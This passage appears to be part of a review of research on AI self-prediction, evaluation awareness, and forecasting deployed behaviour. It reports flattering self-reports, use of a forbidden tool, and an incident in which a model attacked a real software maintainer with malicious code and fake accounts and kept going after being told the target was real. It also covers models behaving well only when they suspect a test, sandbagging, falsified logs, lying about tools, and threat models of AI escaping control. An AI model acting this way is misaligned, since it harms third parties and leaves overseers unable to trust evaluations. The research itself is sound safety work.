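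The best-known evidence that a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can comes from *Looking Inward*. Its questions were about a model's short reply to a given prompt, such as what the second character would be or whether the model would choose the option that makes more money. Before any training on this task, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and GPT-4o on as many examples of Llama's behaviour. On kinds of prompt that neither had seen in this training, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on its own behaviour and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o's.

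The researchers suggest that the model works out its reply internally and then reads off the feature it was asked about. Asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it would arrive at "Fuji" and answer "u". The predictions succeeded only for short replies. The models could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, and the training did not consistently improve their results on tests of self-knowledge less similar to the training tasks.

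A user who asks "Would you deceive me?" wants to know about a tendency across many situations, which is a different matter from the second character of a reply. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested predictions of such tendencies on nine evaluations, including ones for demographic bias, cheating for points, lying under pressure and blackmail. They tested twelve entries: six small or mid-sized models, and Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning. The procedure is easiest to follow in their test of sycophancy:

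1. They split the evaluation into conditions, which here are academic subjects.
2. In each subject, they measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer after a user insisted on a wrong one.
3. In separate conversations, they asked the model how often it would do this in 100 such situations.
4. They calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates across subjects. It would be 1 if the predictions rose and fell exactly in step with the behaviour, and 0 if the two were unrelated. A model that gave the same answer for every subject scored 0.

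They varied both the information behind the prediction and the subject of the question. These are the average correlations with the tested model's behaviour:

| Information | Whom the question was about | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model itself | 0.04 |
| A description of the situation | AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's results in other conditions | The model itself | 0.19 |
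| The same results, shown to a different model | The tested model | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | The model itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test items | AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test items, shown to other models | Each of those other models | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | Nobody (no question) | 0.53 |

Plain self-reports were almost worthless, but more information helped. The most revealing rows keep the information the same and change only the subject of the question. This resembles the experiment suggested by the finding that people predict their peers' generosity better than their own. When models saw the exact items, asking about "capable AI agents in general" predicted a model's behaviour about as well as asking about the model itself, and the difference of 0.04 could easily be chance. Other models' reports about *themselves* predicted a model's behaviour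 better than its own self-report did.

Blandfort and Pawar also found that models' answers correlated almost as well with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with their own (0.27). When six models read their own and one another's test records, they made no better use of their own. When models describe themselves, they seem to be applying a rough theory of how AI assistants behave.

One possible excuse for the models is that there was nothing individual to know, because they all behave alike. To check this, Blandfort and Pawar estimated what share of a model's variation between conditions is its own rather than common to all the models:

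$$1-\left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2 .$$

Here r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and c is the highest correlation that random measurement error would allow. If r is 0.45 and c is 0.9, three quarters of the variation is specific to the model. The share was only about 4% for accuracy in academic subjects, where models mostly do badly in the same subjects. It was up to about 97% in an evaluation where the model acts as an airline's customer service agent and a customer keeps demanding something the airline's policy forbids. Other models' behaviour did not help predict a model's policy violations, so self-knowledge would have been especially useful. Yet models that had read the opening of each case predicted their own violations with a correlation of only 0.11. This may be partly because it is hard to foresee how a long conversation will go.

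The figure of 0.53 for other models' behaviour requires those models' results in the same conditions, which nobody has for an untested situation. Blandfort and Pawar use it to measure how much models have in common, not as a standard that self-predictions must beat.

Of thirteen outcomes predicted before the final data were scored, nine came out as stated, one did in part and three did not. One of the three failures concerned an earlier sign that models had some knowledge of their own on two of the evaluations, which disappeared in the new data. Plain self-reports from the three frontier models were no more accurate than those from smaller models, but the margin of error is too wide to rule out a modest improvement.

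### Flattering answers

Asking a model about itself reliably produced more favourable answers than asking it about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means bad behaviour, plain self-reports were 15 percentage points lower than the same model's answers about agents in general. Self-reports made with the exact items in view were 9 points lower. On academic accuracy, where a high rate is good, models rated themselves 7 points higher.

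The extreme case was PropensityBench, an evaluation that puts a model under growing pressure to use a forbidden tool. All twelve entries predicted 0% use in every condition. Three of them, two versions of GPT-5.5 and one of Claude Sonnet 5, never used the tool in the final test, but the other nine used it 42% of the time on average. Since every entry gave the same prediction, an observer could not use it to tell which ones would misbehave. These denials are an instance of the common-cause objection.

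The wording seems to matter because "Would you?" invites a statement of policy. Models often answered "I would not" and gave a probability of exactly 0%, but when asked the same question about a typical AI assistant, they estimated how often the behavior happens. In Moran's terms, the first question is deliberative and the second is theoretical. Spelling out the misconduct made the denials stronger. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite first predicted that it would cheat for points 75% of the time, but its prediction fell to zero when the question described cheating as picking a wrong answer because it earned more points.

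Developers can ask a model about misbehaviour without asking it to admit to any. Blandfort and Pawar described two situations and asked in which one the model was more likely to misbehave. The answers had a correlation of 0.22 with the model's behaviour, compared with 0.04 for plain self-reports. Developers can use these answers to rank situations by risk, but not to estimate how often the model will misbehave.

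They also recommend asking about AI agents in general, since the answers are less biased and just as well correlated with behaviour. For estimates of a rate, however, this reduced the average bias without making individual estimates more accurate. With the exact items, answers about AI agents in general were too low by 2 percentage points on average, compared with 9 for self-predictions, but individual estimates were off by an average of 24 points, compared with 23. The bias was smaller because some large overestimates cancelled out the underestimates. From a description alone, for example, answers about AI agents in general overstated cheating for points by 31 points, while self-reports were 2 points too low.

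### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) mostly asked models narrower questions, such as whether a particular edit to a prompt would change their answer. A model can score well on such questions without any self-knowledge. If edits change its answer only 5% of the time, it will be right 95% of the time by always answering "no".

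Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a *dummy predictor*, which knows how the model behaves overall but ignores the particular example:

$$\text{skill}=\text{model's score}-\text{dummy predictor's score}.$$

The dummy always gives the more common answer to yes-or-no questions and the average for rates. Skill is the model's score minus the dummy's, so a model that scores 0.95 has a skill of 0 if the dummy also scores 0.95. The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average skill of 0.147 over nine kinds of question. A model can't score above 1, so its skill can't exceed 1 minus the dummy's score. Where the dummy scores 0.8, even perfect self-prediction has a skill of only 0.2. The models still had plenty of room to improve, though less than Zeng and colleagues imply when they call 0.147 far from the ceiling of 1.

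One failure involved Claude Opus 4.7 and a request for a function that returns the largest item in a list. In five samples, the model wrote an explicit loop twice and used Python's built-in `max` function three times. The edited prompt also told it to introduce three variables named `for_`, `while_` and `range_`, and all five samples then contained a loop. Asked whether the edit would change its use of loops, the model said no. It reasoned that it would probably still use `max` and just assign the extra variables as dummies. That is a sensible account of what a programmer might do, but it isn't what this model did. (Five samples are few, and the first prompt was already close to an even split, so some of these changes of majority will be chance.)

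Zeng and colleagues found a clearer failure with a school mathematics problem whose answer is 623. When they added a short misleading statement to the prompt, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten. Both models, when shown the original and edited prompts, predicted that the addition would not change their answers.

### What training can teach

Training can improve these predictions. Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning on questions from roughly 100 datasets, and average skill rose in all three model families they trained. Training on one kind of question often helped with others, though unevenly. Training on long simulated conversations improved two models' skill on the ordinary questions but reduced a third model's.

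Better predictions need not come from introspection. Zeng and colleagues asked trained models to predict one another's behaviour, and a Qwen model predicted a Llama model's behaviour better than the Llama model did. In another pairing, models had an advantage in predicting themselves on one kind of question. Zeng and colleagues conclude that success depends at least as much on a model's general ability as on whether it is predicting its own behaviour.

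A further problem is that training a model to predict its own behaviour can change that behaviour, because the same weights produce both the predictions and the behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their habit of saying yes, measured by how much more often a model endorses something when "yes" is the endorsing answer than when "no" is. All four models became better at predicting this habit, but the training also changed it. After training, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with its old behaviour and 0.85 with its new behaviour. Developers could measure the new behaviour and train again, but that might change it again, so they would need to reach a point where further training no longer changed the behaviour. Gemma-4-31B almost reached that point in one round, since its behaviour barely changed.

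(The text of the paper gives Llama-3.3-70B as the model that partly describes its former self. The figures reported for Llama point the other way, with correlations of 0.93 for its new behaviour and 0.74 for its old.)

How much this matters depends on the training. Zeng and colleagues also took most of their correct answers from the model as it was before training. In one comparison, they updated the answers as the model changed, which made no significant difference to the results. Anyone who trains a model to predict itself can check this by measuring its behaviour again after training.

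### Why the studies disagree

The three studies of conduct reach different conclusions about whether models know themselves better than others know them.

| Study | What the model predicted | Rival forecast | Advantage for the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Looking Inward* | A feature of one short reply, after training | From another model trained on the same behaviour | Large for three of four models |
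| Zeng and colleagues | How often an edit would change its answer, after training | From another trained model | Present in some pairings only |
| Blandfort and Pawar | Rates of behaviour over many situations, mostly without training | Answers about AI in general, or from other models | None that they could detect |

Part of the disagreement arises because a model can evidently learn to predict its reply to a given prompt without learning how it tends to behave. Blandfort and Pawar repeated the kind of training used in *Looking Inward*, and it again improved accuracy about single replies, from 45.8% to 73.6% for Llama-3.3-70B. The model's reports about its tendencies hardly improved, with a correlation of 0.18 before training and 0.19 after.

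Blandfort and Pawar offer a hypothesis about why. When a network reads a prompt, it computes something about its upcoming reply that training can teach it to report. But it doesn't compute how often it behaves a certain way across thousands of situations while reading any one of them, so training can only teach it that rate as a fact, and the fact won't extend to other kinds of situation.

That doesn't explain why Zeng and colleagues found no consistent advantage, since they too trained models and asked about particular prompts. One possible explanation is that their examples include written reasoning, while *Looking Inward* did not let models reason in writing before they answered. Reasoning lets a model draw on general knowledge of how language models behave, which would favour the more capable predictor over the model being predicted. But the studies also differ in their models, training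 methods and questions, so the conflicting results may have other causes.

### What a self-prediction adds to an outside forecast

Developers often have better evidence than a model's predictions about itself, such as its internal activity. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025), researchers trained *probes*, small classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input. The probes predicted how a model would behave from its activity while it read a prompt, before it had produced any output. A warning system built on them reduced successful jailbreaks by 91%. Despite the paper's title, the predictions come from the researchers' classifiers, which extract information from the network's activity whether or not the model could report it in words. Probes learn from examples of the behaviour, so it is uncertain how well they work in conditions that nobody has observed,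 though these ones did work on some new datasets.

Developers can also test how a model behaves instead of asking it to predict its own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar had another AI system write scenarios from a short description of each condition, then observed what the tested model did in them. Across all nine evaluations, behaviour in these scenarios was a poor predictor of behaviour in the evaluation itself, with a correlation of 0.14. But on the evaluation with blackmail, leaks and lethal inaction, the correlation was 0.56, compared with 0.30 for predictions based on other models' behaviour and 0.18 for the model's own predictions from the exact test material. On that evaluation, the scenarios therefore gave observers information specific to each model, and more of it than they got from the model's own predictions.

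Blandfort and Pawar found that a model's plain self-report added no detectable information for an observer who already knew how other models behaved in the same conditions. A model's prediction from the exact items added a little. Its correlation with behaviour was 0.12 after they controlled for the other models' behaviour, so it explained less than 2% of the remaining variation. The gain came mainly from the evaluations of demographic bias and sycophancy, and it may not reflect self-knowledge, because any model might have achieved it by reading the items carefully. A forecast that combined both sources did about as well on each evaluation as the better source alone.

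Models' forecasts of their own success are more useful, because most models are better than chance at ranking tasks by how likely they are to succeed at them. A developer with a record of outcomes can correct the models' overconfidence with the method Foster and Hart describe, as long as new tasks resemble those in the record.

A model's prediction of its own conduct is most useful when no one has measured that conduct. Even then, it is mostly a forecast about AI assistants in general, and a developer could get an equally good one by asking a different model. Models also tend to predict that they will behave better than they do, which is another reason to give more weight to a model's admission that it would misbehave than to its denial.

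All these comparisons treat a model's behaviour in tests as its true behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their controls could not detect whether a model had recognised that it was being evaluated. Some frontier models never misbehaved in certain tests, possibly because they noticed they were being tested. If so, their predictions of good conduct would match those test results but could still be wrong about deployment.

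## What if the system can tell a test from real use?

Most of the shifts discussed so far don't depend on whether developers are gathering evidence. A new scanner, for example, changes a hospital's images whether or not anyone is checking the program that reads them. But a language model can reason about its situation, so it may behave differently in what it takes to be a test than in what it takes to be real use. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test *evaluation awareness*.

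A driver who obeys the speed limit only near speed cameras will have a perfect record on camera, however many photographs the police take. An assistant that is honest only when it suspects a test would have a similar record. This is the "honest until C" problem from Goodman's riddle, with real use as C. It is more worrying than the power grid version because C occurs in every deployed conversation. Training may also encourage such a rule, since a model can earn higher rewards by working out how its developers grade a task.

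### Behaviour that is too dangerous to test

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the underlying problem in an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* Developers may one day give an AI system options that would let it escape human control, and rely on it to reject them. Carlsmith calls situations with such options "dangerous inputs". Developers can train and test the system only on safe inputs, because testing it on a dangerous one would carry the risk they want to rule out. If the system takes control, they can't correct the mistake and try again. Carlsmith calls this challenge "generalization without room for mistakes".

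Five difficulties make it worse:

1. **Judging behaviour.** Even on safe inputs, developers may be unable to tell whether a system is honest or whether its complicated work is sound. If they unknowingly reward lies, they may teach it to lie.
2. **Producing good behaviour.** Developers can recognise bad behaviour without being able to train it away. They know that jailbreaks work, for example, but have not managed to stop them.
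3. **Getting data.** Some situations would be safe to test but are out of reach. Nobody can observe how a system behaves after someone has really cured cancer, or train it on thousands of tasks that each take months. Safe inputs also become scarcer as systems improve, since even talking to an extremely manipulative system could be dangerous.
4. **Opposition from the system.** A system may actively work against its developers' safety efforts, for instance by deliberately doing badly on a task.
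5. **Opacity.** Developers could predict behaviour on new inputs more easily if they understood how the system reaches its decisions, but they mostly don't.

Carlsmith also gives reasons for hope. We can be confident that a close friend wouldn't kill us, even if they've never had the chance. Engineers landed people on the moon on the first attempt. And a system only has to behave safely on the dangerous inputs it will meet, not on every imaginable one.

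The first two comparisons are less reassuring than they seem. We trust the friend partly because we know how people in general behave when they have the chance to kill a friend, and we have no such record for AI systems with real power. The engineers knew the physics of the trip to the moon and had rehearsed most of the steps separately.

The point about actual inputs is stronger. It means developers don't need the kind of guarantee Agarwal considers, which would cover every possible input. In the later essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that even a system with alien motives can follow instructions safely "on the inputs that matter". But developers still need some idea of which inputs those will be, and users and attackers choose many of them.

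Carlsmith thinks the task becomes much easier if developers can rule out the fourth difficulty, opposition from the system. They could then study the system much as psychologists study people, but faster and more cheaply. They could try a vast range of safe prompts, change one detail at a time to find out what triggers a bad response, and repeat these tests after each stage of training. They could also study how behaviour changes from one kind of safe input to another, to help predict how it will change from safe inputs to dangerous ones. If the system is hiding its tendencies, however, this data may show only how it behaves when it expects to be watched.

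### Why some difference always remains

Developers can make tests more realistic, but there is one difference that they can't remove. The post *Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift* deals with the change from harmless tests to deployment in which a system can do damage. The argument for taking this *safe-to-dangerous shift* seriously runs as follows:

1. Developers can't yet trust a system that they are still testing, so they have to prevent it from doing serious harm during the test.
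2. A system is useful in deployment only if it can affect the world, which means it could also do harm there.
3. So tests always differ from deployment in at least this respect.
4. A capable enough system might detect the difference and behave well only when its actions can do no harm.

The same difficulty affects attempts to measure evaluation awareness. To find out whether a new model can tell tests from deployment, developers need examples of both, but they have no examples of its deployment until they release it. If they used a second set of tests to stand in for deployment, the model might correctly recognise both sets as tests and so fail to separate them. That result would not show whether it could recognise real deployment. Developers could instead look for signs of awareness in the network's internal activity, but they would need deployment data to check that they had read the signs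 correctly.

The argument shows that a difference exists, but not that a particular system can detect it. A model that sends a command to delete a database may get the same reply whether the database is real or simulated. Developers may be able to put a limit on how much a system could detect, which depends on its abilities and on the quality of the test.

### Letting people try to spot the test

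The post proposes such a limit for systems of roughly human expert ability. Developers can't safely let an untrusted model explore a real deployment to see what it notices, but they can let trusted people do so. The experiment would work like this:

1. A team of experts, with help from language models, works in a mixture of environments. Some closely copy the developers' tests. In others the experts have real access to coding tools, a computer cluster and the internet.
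2. The experts investigate each environment and try to work out which kind it is.
3. Developers also train a classifier, built from the language model itself, on labelled records of what the experts did and saw. This matters because language models can infer surprising things from small amounts of text, and may pick up clues that people miss.
4. If neither the experts nor the classifier can tell the environments apart, a model of similar ability probably couldn't either.

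Many of the differences between people and models make a test easier for people to spot. For example, people notice how long a reply takes, while a model sees only the text and any timestamps in it. If people fail to spot a test despite these extra clues, that is better evidence that a model would fail too.

The post acknowledges a gap in step 3. The classifier sees the records only after the experts have finished exploring, whereas a model could use its own inferences to decide where to look next. The experiment would also be expensive and, according to the post, probably wouldn't work for systems far beyond human ability.

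One reader raised a more basic objection in the comments. A system trying to cause a catastrophe would only need to act once, so it could wait for the strongest evidence that it had been deployed in, say, a billion conversations. Developers can't learn how convincing that evidence would be from far fewer tests. The objection is sound, so the method could support an estimate of how a model usually behaves, but not a claim that it will never do something catastrophic.

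Developers don't have to test every kind of situation, however. If they choose at random which kinds to test, and the system doesn't know which they chose, it risks being caught if it misbehaves in any of them. Tax inspectors rely on the same effect by auditing a random sample of returns.

Even a complete success would leave the ordinary risk that a model's training doesn't carry over to new conditions.

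### How often models suspect a test

Current models often suspect they are being tested. Sometimes they write this in their reasoning, but sometimes researchers find signs of it only in the network's internal activity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered this possibility in about 29% of transcripts from the company's main set of behavioural tests. The rate was highest in the scenarios most relevant to loss of control, such as those about resisting shutdown.

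A stricter measure counts a transcript only if evaluation awareness seems to have influenced something the model chose to do. Claude Mythos 5.2 had a rate of 43% on this measure, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by the LessWrong user cheema, explains that Anthropic had an investigator examine the model's internal activity and a judge model decide which transcripts counted. The system card does not report whether this influence made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples when the model reasoned at length. These rates come from different tests and methods, so they can't be used to rank the companies' models.

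Awareness also seems to increase with ability. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues studied 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that internal signs of awareness grew steadily with size.

Models can become aware that they are being tested even without training that uses safety tests. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), researchers at OpenAI studied copies of the o3 model saved during a stage of training that was meant only to improve its abilities. The share of alignment test samples in which the model mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% at the start of that stage to 20.6% by the end. The model also reasoned more about how its work would be graded and who might be watching, which the researchers call *metagaming*.

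One worry is that a model may behave well because it expects someone to check its work. Such a model would also behave well in deployment whenever it believed someone was monitoring it, but not necessarily at other times.

Developers can't assume that a model has stopped thinking about tests just because it has stopped mentioning them. In one OpenAI scenario, o3 was under pressure to falsify a log. Between the end of the ability-focused stage of training and the model's release, metagaming in that scenario fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest for good reasons or had learned to leave its thoughts about grading unwritten. In another scenario, metagaming and misconduct both increased.

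### Replaying an attack on a real person

In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real person during a test because it had classified the person as part of the exercise. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had given the model hacking puzzles in which the goal was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

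During the incident, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas". An obvious explanation is that it made an innocent mistake and would have stopped if it had known that they were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident in a simulator with no internet access:

1. In a long task, a model periodically writes a summary of its progress and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code.
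2. They added up to 16 clarifications, which indicated or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real.
3. They let the model continue and recorded whether it went on with the attack. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.
4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether attacking would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules of the exercise.

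Given about four clarifications or more, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But the clarifications did not lower the rate of attack, and even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 replays.

Five of the six other models in the main comparison also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm someone. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. For some models, the size of this gap between their answers and their actions depended on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all of them Claude models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that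 in Anthropic's own replays, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time from one point in the transcript, and three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time.

Mythos 5's answers weren't predictions of its own behavior, because the questions were about harm and scope. But anyone who had relied on those sensible answers would have expected the model to stop.

Mythos 5 often had bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. When asked directly, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project in 90% of its answers, although many human programmers keep such files. Sometimes it even cited the fact that the year was 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of invalid reason, all favouring the conclusion that the target was fake. They infer that the model was doing something like motivated reasoning, in which its conclusion about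 the target depended partly on whether that conclusion would let it finish the task.

The replays were unavoidably simulations too, so a model that disbelieved the clarifications would have been right. This is a weakness, but the original attack was on a real person, which makes the result harder to dismiss on those grounds.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran a broader evaluation with 100 simulated hacking scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rates for the newer Claude models were much lower, at 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 0% for Opus 5.5. But these models also mentioned a possible alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better conduct and how much from better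 recognition of tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about this.

A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual if it thinks someone is testing its ethics, but worse if it thinks its target is fake, because it then expects to do no harm. Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so its rate of 32% might be higher than its rate against real targets. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports a similar difference in a smaller model, Qwen3-32B. The model was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request when it thought the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it thought the user was testing its limits.

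### When awareness undermines a good result

Some researchers conclude that good test results are becoming less informative. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* argues that a system's awareness of being tested undermines the conclusions people draw from evaluations unless developers counteract it. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* warns that safety certificates may end up based on unreliable data.

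Others point out that a model's awareness of being tested matters only if it changes the model's behaviour. An honest accountant, for example, knows when the auditors are there but keeps the same books after they leave. The post by cheema calls this property *evaluation invariance*, and Anthropic asks for it in Claude's Constitution. If a model has this property, its test results are as informative as they would be if it didn't suspect a test.

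This second view is right about what matters, but developers can't just assume that a model is invariant. If it isn't, the strength of their evidence depends on how many of the tests it recognises. Suppose a model passes all of 10,000 tests, and would have passed any it recognised whatever its real tendencies. If it recognised none, the developers can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than about 3 times in 10,000. If it recognised 40%, only 6,000 of the tests are informative, and the limit rises to about 5 in 10,000. If it recognised 99%, only 100 are informative, and the limit rises to about 3 in 100.

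By this calculation, awareness rates like those in recent system cards would weaken a good result without making it worthless. But the calculation assumes that researchers can detect whenever the model suspects a test, and that the tests it didn't recognise are similar to the ones it did. The results for Mythos Preview cast doubt on the second assumption, because the model was most suspicious in the most dangerous scenarios.

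The simplest way to check whether a model behaves differently when it believes it is being tested is to tell it that it is, changing nothing else. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the researcher peralice added a line to one task saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a quick one, and its only task was chosen because it had been the most revealing in earlier work. *Value Leakage* (2026), which examines how models' own values bias their answers, reports that a similar note reduced the bias of almost every model tested.

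When a note like this improves a model's behaviour, the behaviour depends on whether the model thinks it is in a test. But *Value Leakage* points out that the improvement also makes the original result more credible, because the note should make little difference to a model that already thinks it is in a test. Fable 5.2's 34% without the note is therefore probably closer than its 7% with it to how the model would behave on that task if it suspected nothing. Knowing about the test clearly did not stop Fable 5.1 from cheating, since it cheated in more than half of the runs even when it had been told.

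The note doesn't help with a model that already behaves perfectly, because its rate of misconduct can't fall any further. In most of peralice's other tasks, Fable 5.2 almost never cheated. To find out whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test, researchers have to remove that suspicion.

In a 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 to follow rules against deception, which reduced its covert misconduct from 13% to 0.4%. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that misconduct rose when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from the models' written reasoning, and fell when they added such thoughts. So at least part of the improvement may have come from better recognition of tests. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo says the researchers had filtered such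 thoughts out of the training examples, but the model's awareness of being tested still rose during training.

Researchers can also suppress a model's awareness of being tested inside the network. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview, reports that this made the model more willing to help with misuse but had little effect on deception or attempts to gain power. If that is right, awareness of a test can affect one kind of behavior and not another, so developers need to check each kind separately.

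*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* tests suppression on a model trained to have a harmless habit of writing Python code in a certain style only during evaluations. Suppressing the model's awareness of being evaluated made it write code as it would in deployment. The researchers could verify this because they had created the habit themselves. Developers who suppress awareness in an ordinary model have no known deployment behavior to compare with, so they can't be sure they have removed all of its suspicion.

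Another option is to write tests that arouse less suspicion. Anthropic found that more plausible scenarios lowered awareness rates across the ten models it tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used tests that models could not reliably tell from real deployment data, and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. This is better evidence of good conduct than a clean result in a test that the models recognised. It supports predictions about similar ordinary work, but not about Carlsmith's dangerous inputs, because the models never had the power to cause a catastrophe.

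A model's awareness that it is being tested weakens bad results much less than good ones. A model's claim that its surroundings are fake does not excuse its misbehavior, because Mythos 5 made the same claim when its target was a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation.

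## Can developers forecast deployed behaviour before release?

Developers who write their own tests have to guess what users will ask, and models often recognise that they are being tested. Both problems shrink if developers instead give a new model real conversations that people had with an earlier one. OpenAI did this with its employees' tasks before it released GPT-6 Astra. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) checked how well such deployment simulations had forecast the behaviour of earlier OpenAI models.

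### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method has five steps:

1. Researchers draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off just after one of the user's messages.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. For each kind of misbehaviour, researchers fix the instructions for an AI grader. The share of the new replies that it flags is their forecast.
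5. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecasts.

Mukundan and colleagues argued that past conversations aren't enough to identify the process that will generate future ones. Deployment simulation nevertheless assumes that next month's conversations will be similar enough to last month's, and step 5 tests this assumption. Covariate shift holds for the model's behaviour as long as its weights and settings stay the same, so the main risks are that users start asking for different things, or that the simulation gives the model inputs that differ from those in the real product.

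Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: about 700,000 with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They left out business customers, programmers using OpenAI's API, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The forecasts therefore apply to only part of how people use these models.

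The researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as hate or encouraging a user to depend on the model. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as claiming to have finished a task. Before looking at the results for GPT-5.4, they registered three hypotheses:

- Simulation forecasts better than assuming that each rate will stay the same as it was with the previous model.
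- It forecasts better than Challenging Prompts, an OpenAI test made up of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave.
- No new kind of misaligned behaviour will occur in about 0.003% of replies or more.

### How accurate the forecasts were

A developer deciding whether to release a model may want to know which problems will get worse. Over three successive releases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, including those that Challenging Prompts doesn't cover, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of such changes.

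The gap of 92% to 54% somewhat overstates the simulation's advantage. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were ties on extremism, where neither the old nor the new model failed any prompt. Without those cases, the simulation got 9 out of 10 directions right and Challenging Prompts got 7. Developers also can't tell beforehand which rates will change by that much. In all 27 comparisons, whatever the size of the change, the simulation got 20 directions right and Challenging Prompts got 16.

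The method also forecasts the rates themselves. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Rate with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Mentioning in its reasoning that it is being evaluated | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
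| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was a real success, because nobody could have made it from the previous model's record. The forecast for fabricated facts was worse than no forecast, because it implied that the rate would halve, but the rate rose by a fifth.

Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some of these behaviours are more than a hundred times as common as others, so even a forecaster who knows only which are common and which are rare will achieve a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing the rates from GPT-5.2. Both methods had a median error of roughly a factor of 1.5.

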